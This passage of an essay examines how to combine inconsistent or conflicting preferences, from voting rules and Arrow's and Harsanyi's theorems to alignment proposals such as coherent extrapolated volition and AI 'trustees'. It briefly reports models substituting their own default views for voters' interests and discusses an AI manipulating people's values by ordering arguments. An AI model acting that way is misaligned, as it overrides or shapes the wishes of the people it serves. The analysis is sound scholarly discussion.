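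It's hard to see what an average of the poll and the vote would measure, though Robinson thinks the truth probably lies between them and that some sensible average would be fair. In Nevada the average would be about 68 per cent, which estimates neither how many people like the idea of background checks nor how many wanted that law. The vote seems the better guide to whether to adopt a particular measure, provided that voters understood it, because it compares one complete proposal with the existing law, which is the choice the state faces. The vote is nearly useless for finding out which other proposals people would have preferred, and a poll is the only practical source for that.

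Even if researchers followed the same people from the poll to the ballot, they couldn't be certain how many contradicted themselves, because ballots are secret and they would have to rely on what voters said they did.

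## Repairing and combining inconsistent preferences

A government that wants to act on a voter's preferences still needs a ranking when she has contradicted herself. It could use the consistent ranking that departs least from her answers. But there are several ways to measure that departure, and they can produce different winners.

### Two repairs of one cycle

Suppose a voter would pay $5 to have budget A rather than B, $2 to have B rather than C, and $3 to have C rather than A. Her preferences form a cycle, so a trader could charge her $10 in total for three swaps that return her to the budget she started with.

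One way to repair the cycle is to reverse the comparison she feels least strongly about, which is B over C. This puts C above both A and B, and A is already above B, so her repaired ranking is C, A, B.

Another way is to give each budget a score, and choose the scores so that the differences between them match her amounts as closely as possible. If the scores are *a*, *b* and *c*, we minimise

(*a* − *b* − 5)² + (*b* − *c* − 2)² + (*c* − *a* − 3)²

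Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed this least-squares method, now called HodgeRank, for data such as film ratings. When every pair has been compared, the solution is simple. As Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, explains, we add up each option's margins, counting losses as negative, and divide by the number of options:

- A: (5 − 3)/3 = 2/3
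- B: (2 − 5)/3 = −1
- C: (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3

The ranking is now A, C, B. Both repairs put B last, but they put different worlds first. A beats B by so much that HodgeRank puts A above C, even though she would pay $3 to have C instead of A. HodgeRank's ranking contradicts two of her three comparisons, while the other repair's ranking, C, A, B, contradicts only one.

HodgeRank also measures how badly the scores fit. For example, they put A ahead of B by 5/3, but she said 5. All three differences are off by 10/3, a third of the $10 the trader could collect. The squares of her amounts add up to 38 and the squares of the errors to about 33, so by this measure the cycle accounts for 88 per cent of her stated preferences. Jiang and colleagues say that when this share is large, there may be no reasonable overall ranking, so they would probably not recommend acting on A's narrow lead.

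### Choosing between repairs

Least squares makes sense if the voter has an underlying score for each budget and her answers are noisy measurements of the differences between those scores. Her answer about A and B is then also indirect evidence about A and C. Reversing her weakest preference makes more sense if we think her strong preferences should be kept and a weak one is the easiest to give up.

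However, Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles needn't come from error. One person can have cyclic preferences if she judges the options by several criteria. In that case she has no true ranking for us to estimate, so when we remove the cycles we are deciding which of her preferences to ignore. That decision is a value judgment that we can't derive from the mathematics.

People who agree that we should overrule as little as possible can still disagree about how to measure that. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, show that three well-known voting rules measure it differently. Each rule raises the margin of every overruled comparison to some power *p* and picks the ranking with the smallest total. If *p* is close to zero, the rule minimizes the number of overruled comparisons. If *p* is 1, it minimizes the sum of their margins, which is Kemeny's rule. If *p* is large, overruling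 one large margin counts for more than overruling many smaller ones. This gives the same result as Ranked Pairs, which accepts comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

For the voter's three budgets, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs both give the ranking C, A, B. With four options, the two rules can give different rankings, as they do when C beats D by 11 votes, B beats D by 9, D beats A by 7, A beats B by 5, A beats C by 3, and B beats C by 1.

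| Method | Ranking | Margins overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | A, B, C, D | 7 |
| Ranked Pairs | B, C, D, A | 5, 3 |
| HodgeRank | C, B, A, D | 7, 5, 3, 1 |

Kemeny's rule overrules the margin of 7 because the alternative is to overrule margins of 5 and 3, which add up to 8. Ranked Pairs keeps the margin of 7 and overrules the two smaller ones, which moves A from first place to last. HodgeRank produces a different winner from either. When every voter has ranked every option, HodgeRank gives the same ranking as the Borda score.

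Jiang and colleagues cite a proof by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin that limits how far Kemeny's rule and the Borda score can disagree. Each method always ranks the other's winner above the other's last-placed option, but their rankings can otherwise differ in any way. Tran found no such limit when comparing HodgeRank with two other scoring methods, one of which is widely used in business decisions. Given either method and any two rankings of four or more options, some set of comparisons makes HodgeRank produce one ranking and that method produce the other, even if the rankings are exact opposites. This result doesn't show how often such disagreements occur in real data.

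If the margins in a cycle are all equal, there is no weakest link, and *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) notes that the result depends on which links we remove. In the budget cycle with three equal groups, any of the three packages could come first. HodgeRank gives all three the same score, which at least doesn't favour one arbitrarily.

### Counting edits

Often we know which options a person prefers but not how strongly. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav proposes drawing an arrow from each option to every option the person likes less. We then look for the complete ranking we can reach by adding and deleting the fewest arrows.

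Often several consistent rankings are equally close to the original preferences. If someone prefers A to B and has said nothing about C, then C could go first, second or last, and each ranking requires adding two preferences. In niplav's example with seven options and a cycle, 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings tied for closest. The average number of closest rankings rose from about two with two options to about 40 with six. The program also has to try every possible ranking, so it quickly becomes too slow as options are added. Ten options have 3.6 million rankings, and ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 packages to rank.

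The method also treats missing preferences as defects. Adding an arrow where the person had no preference counts as the same amount of change as deleting an arrow for a preference she had. niplav asks whether adding information to someone's preferences changes them more than removing some. Adding an arrow seems worse than leaving the gap for the person who can't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because she may have no preference to record.

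### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Many economists who study irrational behaviour treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, and use those preferences to judge what is good for her. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that these economists imagine a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts people's choices, but the economists simply assume that it contains an agent with consistent preferences.

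In one experiment, researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Being handed a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Averaging the two values gives $5.12, which neither group reported.

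In another experiment, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one when they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of day seems irrelevant to what someone should eat next week, but knowing that doesn't settle whether she should have an apple or a Mars bar. Similarly, someone who makes the usual Allais choices would have to change one of them to satisfy the independence axiom, but the axiom doesn't determine which.

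Infante and his colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If a customer picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity because the prices are confusing, we can safely assume she would rather pay less. We have no comparable independent standard for judging the voter's three budgets.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing how a person reasons from whether her attitudes fit together. We can notice that her preferences conflict and ask what would fix that, without imagining a hidden agent who already knows the answer. This seems right, but it leaves open which repair to choose, because the rankings C, A, B and A, C, B would both remove the conflict.

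niplav suggests telling the person about the inconsistency and the best ways to resolve it. This seems the most defensible use of these methods, since she can then choose a repair or reject them all. If she does choose one, she may be forming a new preference rather than discovering an old one. And we can't have this conversation with millions of voters, so in practice somebody would choose the repair for them.

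### Arrow's theorem

Suppose that everyone now has a complete and transitive ranking. We still have to combine the rankings, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing so meets five conditions that each seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them as:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
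- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

The theorem applies to any finite group of two or more people with three or more options. (List and Pettit's theorem is the counterpart for yes-or-no judgments.) Majority rule fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. The Borda score fails independence, as in the earlier example where two voters changed the winner by moving Deficit in their rankings.

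We can prove a simpler version for three voters if we replace non-dictatorship with the stronger condition that the rule treats all voters alike and all options alike. Together with independence, this means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how many voters prefer each. We next consider what the rule does when voters split two to one.

- If it sides with the two, the voters in the budget cycle produce a cycle.
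- If it sides with the one, they produce a cycle in the other direction.
- If it declares a tie, suppose we add a wasteful version of Large State that everyone likes less than the original. Two voters rank both versions above Small State, and the third ranks both below it. Small State then ties with each version, so by transitivity the two versions tie with each other. But everyone prefers the one without the waste.

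Arrow showed that we can't escape by treating voters or options unequally, unless we go as far as having a dictator.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to compare how strongly different people feel. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include cardinal information, meaning numbers that show how much better one option is than another. This relaxes the independence condition, so that the group's ranking of two options still depends only on what people think of those two, but can now take into account how strongly they prefer one to the other. If we can compare people's utilities, adding them up satisfies this version of independence and Arrow's other four conditions.

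Cardinal information doesn't help unless we can compare utilities between people. Each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have an arbitrary zero point and unit, so if we look at only two options, we can make the gap between their utilities any size we like. We then know only which option the person prefers, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

List distinguishes three kinds of comparison, two of which matter here. In a level comparison, we ask whether Anna is at least as well off under one budget as Ben is under another. In a unit comparison, we ask how large Anna's gain from a change is relative to Ben's loss. We only need unit comparisons to rank budgets by total utility, since raising all of Anna's utilities by the same amount raises every total equally. To help whoever is worst off, we need level comparisons.

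### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging result. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that society's preferences do too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

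*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + constant

(*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which others have since repaired.)

The proof first shows that society's utility can depend only on individual utilities, because society must be indifferent between two gambles if each person gets the same utility from both. Suppose a coin toss then decides between two outcomes. Each person's expected utility is the average of her utilities for the two outcomes, and society's expected utility is the average of its own. These averages are consistent only if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

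This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem. Arrow wanted one rule that would work for any combination of rankings, while Harsanyi took one particular set of preferences as given and included preferences between gambles, which Arrow's rankings leave out.

The assumption that society should follow the expected-utility axioms is open to challenge. Suppose Anna and Ben both need an operation, the hospital can perform only one, and society considers the two outcomes equally good. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that society is indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing Anna. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites Diamond's objection as part of a long debate about what the theorem means for ethics and fairness.

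### Why the weights stay open

The theorem barely limits how much each person should count. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) explain in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that requiring society to be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent allows negative weights, which count a person's gains as losses. If we also require society to find one gamble at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight has to be negative. But weights can still be zero, so a society that counts only one person meets the theorem's conditions.

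Suppose there are two voters, one who cares most about services and one who cares most about balancing the budget.

| Package | Services voter | Balance voter | Total, equal weights | Total, Balance voter counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large State | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Deficit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Small State | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Large State wins if the two voters have equal weight, and Small State wins if the Balance voter has more than twice the weight of the Services voter. Both results are consistent with everything the two voters agree on.

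Giving the two voters equal weights has no definite meaning until we have decided how to put their utilities on a common scale. If we measure the Balance voter's utilities from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, his preferences are the same, but with equal weights Small State now wins by 10 to 6.

### Putting people on the same scale

One proposal is to shift and rescale each person's utilities so that, across all the options, they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This prevents people from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. However, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an online post, shows that it gives enormous influence to people with extreme and narrow preferences.

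The post describes Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to every other. With *n* options, equal variance sets his favourite to √(*n* − 1) and each of the others to −1/√(*n* − 1). Because all the options he dislikes have the same utility, his favourite must get a very high number to bring the variance up to 1.

Suppose the options are the 1,024 packages on a ballot with ten yes-or-no issues. Bob's favourite gets a utility of about 32, and every other package gets about −0.03. A voter who considers half of the packages good and half bad, with no finer distinctions, has utilities of 1 and −1, a gap of only 2. Bob can therefore get his package even if 16 such voters all dislike it and all like the same alternative.

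Bob's influence grows with the number of packages. With the 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot, he could outvote 8,192 of these voters. With 68 issues, he could outvote about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. Voters who make finer distinctions would be somewhat harder to outvote, but his advantage would still grow with the number of options. There are vastly more possible worlds than packages, and the number of worlds depends on how finely we describe them. Other voters would also have a reason to pretend to be like Bob.

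We could instead set everyone's best option to 1 and their worst to 0. Bob would then have no more influence than anyone else who felt strongly about his package. But someone who barely cares which budget passes would count as much as someone who might lose her home. The scale also depends on which options we include. Suppose a voter gives Large State 1 and Small State 0, and we then add a plan to abolish all public services, which has no chance of winning. If she prefers Small State to this plan nine times as strongly as she prefers Large State to Small State, Small State moves up to 0.9. Her influence over the choice between Large State and Small State then falls to a tenth of what it was.

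So neither method is neutral. To choose between them, we need a view about how much different people's gains and losses should count, and we can't get that view from their preferences alone.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine-learning paper, warns that the theorem fails if people's probabilities differ. This limitation is serious in politics, where people often disagree about what a policy would do.

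Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everybody in the country wants the bridge, but for conflicting reasons. Some think it would sweep away the traditional way of life, and they look forward to that. The others love that way of life and think the bridge would only make it a little more convenient.

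In Mongin's example, an international organisation pays for the bridge. Suppose instead that the country has to pay, and that there is one person of each kind. The utilities are made up, and we assume they are comparable.

| Outcome | Moderniser | Traditionalist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, old way of life ends | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Bridge, old way of life survives | −2 | 1 | −1 |

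The moderniser thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the bridge would end the old way of life, so its expected utility for her is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. The traditionalist puts the chance at 5 per cent, so its expected utility for him is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55. Both therefore want to build it. But their combined utility is −2 if the old way of life ends and −1 if it survives, so a society that gives them equal weight should oppose the bridge whatever probability it uses.

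The moderniser and the traditionalist also couldn't both want the bridge if they agreed on the chance that it would end the old way of life. The moderniser wants it only if that chance is above one quarter, and the traditionalist only if it is below one ninth.

Mongin had proved in 1995 that this is a general problem. Suppose that each person's preferences are coherent in Savage's sense, with their own beliefs and utilities, and that society's preferences must be too. If society must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, then under some technical conditions it has to adopt either one person's beliefs or one person's utilities. If society must respect unanimous indifference as well, there may be no coherent way to combine the preferences.

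Most writers respond to the impossibility by giving up the rule that society must always follow unanimous preferences. Mongin considered keeping the rule only where people agree on both the relevant probabilities and utilities. This restriction avoids the impossibility, but he found it unconvincing because even unanimous beliefs can be a poor guide.

To show this, he describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in a hundred. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is probably even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say no, because the other person almost certainly drew a black one. Someone who drew a black ball will say yes for the same reason. If both say no, the observer can infer that both drew white balls. Two is even, so the observer should reject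 what they both believe.

The observer knows more than either of them only because they haven't heard each other's answers. If they had, they would both change their minds. Poll respondents usually answer separately too, so their agreement about what a policy would do may not be a good reason to believe the policy would do it.

### Combining preferences that have gaps

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone's preferences are complete. Danan and his colleagues dropped this assumption by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one. A person then finds one gamble at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in her set.

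We can apply this to the voter who cared about liberty and security. She rated one package 7 for liberty and 3 for security, and another 4 for liberty and 6 for security. Let *t* be the weight on liberty and 1 − *t* the weight on security. The first package then scores 3 + 4*t* and the second scores 6 − 2*t*, so the first scores higher only when *t* is above one half. If her set of weights includes every value of *t* from 0 to 1, she has a gap between the two packages.

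Danan and his colleagues proved that a version of Harsanyi's result still holds. If society finds one gamble at least as good as another whenever everyone does, then, given a technical condition, society also has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, extended the approach to preferences that also violate the continuity axiom.

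Society can now choose among each person's utility functions as well as among the weights. Suppose a second voter prefers the security package by 1 point, and both voters count equally. The liberty package's lead is then 6*t* − 4, which is positive only when *t* is above two thirds. The first voter's preferences don't determine *t*, so society can either keep every value and leave the two packages unranked, or pick a single value and get a complete ranking. The liberty package wins if society picks 0.9, and the security package wins if it picks 0.5.

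Society's preferences can also have gaps when no individual's do. In the example with the Services and Balance voters, we might agree only that neither should count for more than one and a half times as much as the other. Large State comes first under all these weights, so we could choose it without agreeing on exact weights. If we allowed either voter to count for up to three times as much as the other, society would have no preference between Large State and Small State.

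Accepting gaps also offers a way around Arrow's theorem, which requires a complete ranking. A group could rank one option above another only when everybody does. But in the budget cycle, the three groups don't all rank any pair of packages the same way, so this rule would leave all three packages unranked. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) reports that allowing gaps doesn't help if every ranking, including the group's, must still have an option at least as good as all the others, or one at least as bad. With three or more options, only dictatorships then meet Arrow's other conditions.

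## Proposals for an AI objective when people's preferences conflict

Companies mostly train AI systems on people's judgments of particular answers. Some researchers have proposed more ambitious objectives, under which an AI system would work out what people want overall and act on it. Anyone who designs such an objective has to decide what the system should do when people contradict themselves or one another.

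### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they were better informed, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He calls this hypothetical wish a person's volition. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is box B even though his decision is box A.

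This step would remove many contradictions in people's political answers. The voter in the prisons example changed her answer on longer sentences because she wasn't sure whether the state would build prisons. An AI that could predict whether it would build them would only need her ranking of the packages. The person with three wishes would know that the government can't grant them all, and people who overestimate foreign aid would learn what it costs.

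Other conflicts would remain. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, such as those of someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. He uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would want after more thought. For example, Vincent Sartori, who couldn't decide about a guaranteed income, might end up supporting or opposing it.

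The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. If we simply added up strengths, the minority would have to care more than six times as much per person to win. Checking that would again require comparing strength of feeling between people.

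The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes diverged, it would leave options open. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would leave the problem for a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

If the three groups in the budget cycle kept their rankings after all this extra thought, the AI would find no coherent wish and would leave the budget alone. The current budget would then stay in force, even though most people would prefer a particular alternative. Leaving options open works for decisions that can wait, which a budget can't do for long. Yudkowsky might not mind, since he wanted the AI to settle a few background rules and let people decide the details of their own lives.

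He was more worried that 80 per cent of people might agree, even after extrapolation, to take away the other 20 per cent's say. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI. He also wrote that he might abandon the proposal within a year.

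Letting models of the extrapolated people bargain wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose that if they fail to agree, one of them is picked at random to decide everything. Someone who would use that power to punish everyone else could demand concessions in exchange for giving up his chance at it, and the others would have reason to concede more if his plans were crueller.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

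To extrapolate what someone wants, an AI has to know which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Suppose a woman votes for lower taxes. Here are two explanations:

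- She wants lower taxes, and she chooses what she wants most.
- She wants higher taxes, and she chooses what she wants least.

We can reverse any explanation of her behaviour in this way. The planner *p* turns the reward function *R* into behaviour *p*(*R*), and the reversed planner −*p* treats every reward function as its opposite. Applying −*p* to −*R* gives *p*(*R*) again, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

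Observing the person more wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the AI already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't be enough either, because her answer is also behaviour.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the reversed explanation is hardly any longer than the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and is simply disposed to act as she does, are probably shorter than the true one. A realistic explanation has to describe her biases in detail, including how much more she would demand for a mug once she owned it.

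The mistake could be serious, because whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Nobody believes that voters choose what they want least. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from observation alone. The modest assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out a voter who does the reverse.

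It doesn't settle the harder cases. Suppose a woman in Nevada told a pollster that she favoured background checks and then voted against them. She may have wanted the law and misread the ballot, or she may have opposed it and told the pollster what she thought he wanted to hear, but either way she was trying to get what she wanted.

### A utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong has since tried to supply the missing assumptions. He starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her mind between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. They are facts about how she thinks and not just about what she does, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Armstrong accepts that treating these comparisons as her preferences is itself a normative assumption.

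His procedure has roughly four steps:

1. Find out her partial preferences, using short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change her outlook.
2. Group similar ones together, and extend each so that it compares all possible worlds in that one respect.
3. Weight each by how strongly she holds it, and add them up.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

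*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. We can also apply it to the person with three wishes. Suppose she weights lower taxes at 3, more services at 4 and a balanced budget at 2. She also wishes she were less short-sighted, so we double the weight on a balanced budget.

| Package | Wishes granted | Score | Score after doubling |
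|---|---|---|---|
| Small State | lower taxes, balanced budget | 5 | 7 |
| Large State | more services, balanced budget | 6 | 8 |
| Deficit | lower taxes, more services | 7 | 7 |

Her three wishes no longer contradict one another, because each is now a consideration to weigh against the others. Deficit wins at first, but Large State wins once we include the kind of person she wants to be.

The voter in the prisons example is harder to represent. If we add up positive weights for longer sentences and new prisons, Neither comes last, but she ranks it second. We have to include a partial preference for the two measures to pass or fail together. Giving this a weight of 6, new prisons 4 and longer sentences 0 produces the utilities in her table, which are 10, 6, 4 and 0. So she may support longer sentences without caring about them for their own sake, and we wouldn't learn this from a short question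 about sentences alone.

Armstrong wants a single utility function because he thinks it would stay stable if an AI modified itself and would be easy to apply in new settings. He talks of constructing an adequate function and doesn't claim that it would be a person's true one.

*Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up people's utility functions, each weighted by intensity. One difficulty is that many preferences are about how other people live. Someone may want his neighbours to follow his religion, and it seems wrong to count his preference against neighbours who don't want to. But if we ignored every preference about other people, we would also ignore the wish that everyone should have basic human rights.

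### Whether discussion reduces conflict

Nobody can extrapolate humanity's wishes, but researchers can give people information and time to think, then see whether their preferences still conflict. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, bring them together for a weekend of discussion with one another and experts, and then interview them again. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe the aim as bringing people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would have with unlimited information and reflection. This aim is close to Yudkowsky's idea, applied to one issue at a time.

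In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used nine of these polls, in which people ranked three to five options on 13 issues. For each issue, the researchers tried every left-to-right order of the options and found the largest share of people whose rankings were single-peaked along the same order. The closer this share is to 100 per cent, the less likely a majority cycle is. In the budget cycle the share is two thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.

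| Issues | Number | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed, such as Texas electricity policy | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
| Moderately discussed, such as the goals of that policy | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| Widely discussed, such as the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The share rose by an average of 10 points across all 13 issues. On the issues with a usable test of knowledge, it rose by 15 points among the people who knew the most by the end and by 5 points among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise.

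Agreement about first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four issues. But people seem to have come to agree on what they were arguing about. For example, they may have learned that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas lies between them. Gas then becomes the compromise, and few people will rank it last.

So discussion probably makes cycles less likely, at least on issues people haven't thought much about. But cycles are already rare in political elections, and discussion made no difference on average to the most familiar issues. It would also be much harder for discussion to prevent cycles if people were ranking packages, because with eight packages, only 128 of the 40,320 possible rankings are single-peaked along any given line. Some critics add that it is a lot to expect people with different values to see an issue along the same line.

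The option that beat all the others also changed on eight of the 13 issues. An AI that acted on people's considered preferences might therefore do something quite different from what they now say they want. We can't tell from the polls whether people discovered over the weekend what they had wanted all along or formed new preferences.

### The Habermas Machine

AI systems can also take part in the discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose a winner, with a voting rule that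 prevents very similar statements from splitting the vote. The group then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote new versions.

In one experiment, participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 per cent, although the minority averaged 29 per cent of the group.

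People's own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and his colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, which grew by about 8 points, the equivalent of one person switching to the majority side in one out of every five groups. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

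People can endorse a statement much more easily than they can agree on a ranking. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The machine also dealt with the minimum wage, the retirement age and free childcare as separate questions, so the assembly's members could have agreed on all three and still produced a programme that nobody could pay for.

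The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group can agree on a statement that is based on a factual error. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few studies have tested how well language models do such work.

### Copying people's views or judging their interests

In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his own judgment and would betray them if he followed their opinion instead. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee. A delegate votes as his constituents would.

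Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared AI systems in these two roles. They had a language model invent 100 American voters, and then tested four models, all now well behind the best. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes and a no would be for the voter in the short and the long term. One way of combining these estimates was

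*U* = *α* × (short-term utility) + (1 − *α*) × (long-term utility)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a short-term utility of 30 and a long-term utility of 70, and gives "no" a short-term utility of 60 and a long-term utility of 40. "Yes" wins if *α*, the weight on short-term utility, is below one half, and "no" wins if it is above. The researchers varied *α*, but in a working system somebody would have to choose it.

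They also recorded each model's default answer, given without any information about a voter. The defaults tended to be liberal. On contested issues such as immigration, trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term moved towards these defaults, especially for some groups.

| Invented voters | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
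| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, trustee votes were usually closer to the experts' position. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit of the trustee role. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all these issues, so the votes may reflect those defaults here too, rather than a judgment of each voter's interests. And since the voters were invented, nobody could check what was in their interests.

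Neither a delegate nor a trustee handles contradictory answers well. A delegate that copied the person with three wishes would endorse all three, and someone else would still have to choose a budget. A trustee would choose a budget for her, but on a contested question its choice might depend more on the model's default than on what she wants.

### Reflection that could end in different places

All of these proposals have a problem if what a person would want after reflection depends on how she reflects. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong discusses the Cold War survey about communist reporters, in which the order of the questions changed many people's answers. He argues that most of these people had no true value that a better survey could have found. Someone like Sartori might end up supporting a guaranteed income if he heard about undeserved wealth first,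 or opposing it if he heard about welfare fraud first. An AI that chose the order of the arguments could therefore choose his values and then satisfy them.

One safeguard is to work out what Sartori would conclude after hearing the arguments in many different orders, and to act only on what those conclusions have in common. Yudkowsky's idea of spread has roughly this purpose. The safeguard protects Sartori from manipulation, but it may leave the AI without a position on a guaranteed income. Armstrong's safeguard is to allow very little reflection, which is why he uses short hypothetical questions. However, a person then keeps any prejudices she would have given up after longer thought.

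Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions of reflection might lead to different final results, each the best by its own standard. He didn't think this mattered as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

Armstrong also argues that making vague values precise is "not value-free". In his example, there may be no fact about whether people show their true values when they're drunk, so someone, probably sober, has to decide whether drunken wishes should count. Likewise, there was no neutral reason to double the weight on a balanced budget rather than triple it.

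This objection applies to every proposal, including doing nothing, so it can't be a reason to reject all of them. Armstrong replies that different reasonable methods should at least avoid disasters. This is plausible for extreme outcomes. Almost everybody strongly opposes a world without human contact, so any sensible set of weights should rule it out. The reply is much less reassuring about politics, where a small change in the weights can change which budget wins.

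### Uncertain objectives

Other researchers think that an AI system shouldn't have a single utility function at all. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued this for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He relied on impossibility theorems in population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. The conflict behind them shows up in three worlds, where higher numbers mean better lives and any number above zero means a life worth living:

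- World A has 1 million people at 100.
- World B has the same million people at 101 and another 99 million at 1.
- World C has all 100 million people at 3.

World B seems better than World A, because everyone in A would be better off in B and the extra people in B have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it is far more equal and has more total well-being. But many people think A is better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. These judgments form a cycle, so any utility function has to contradict at least one of them.

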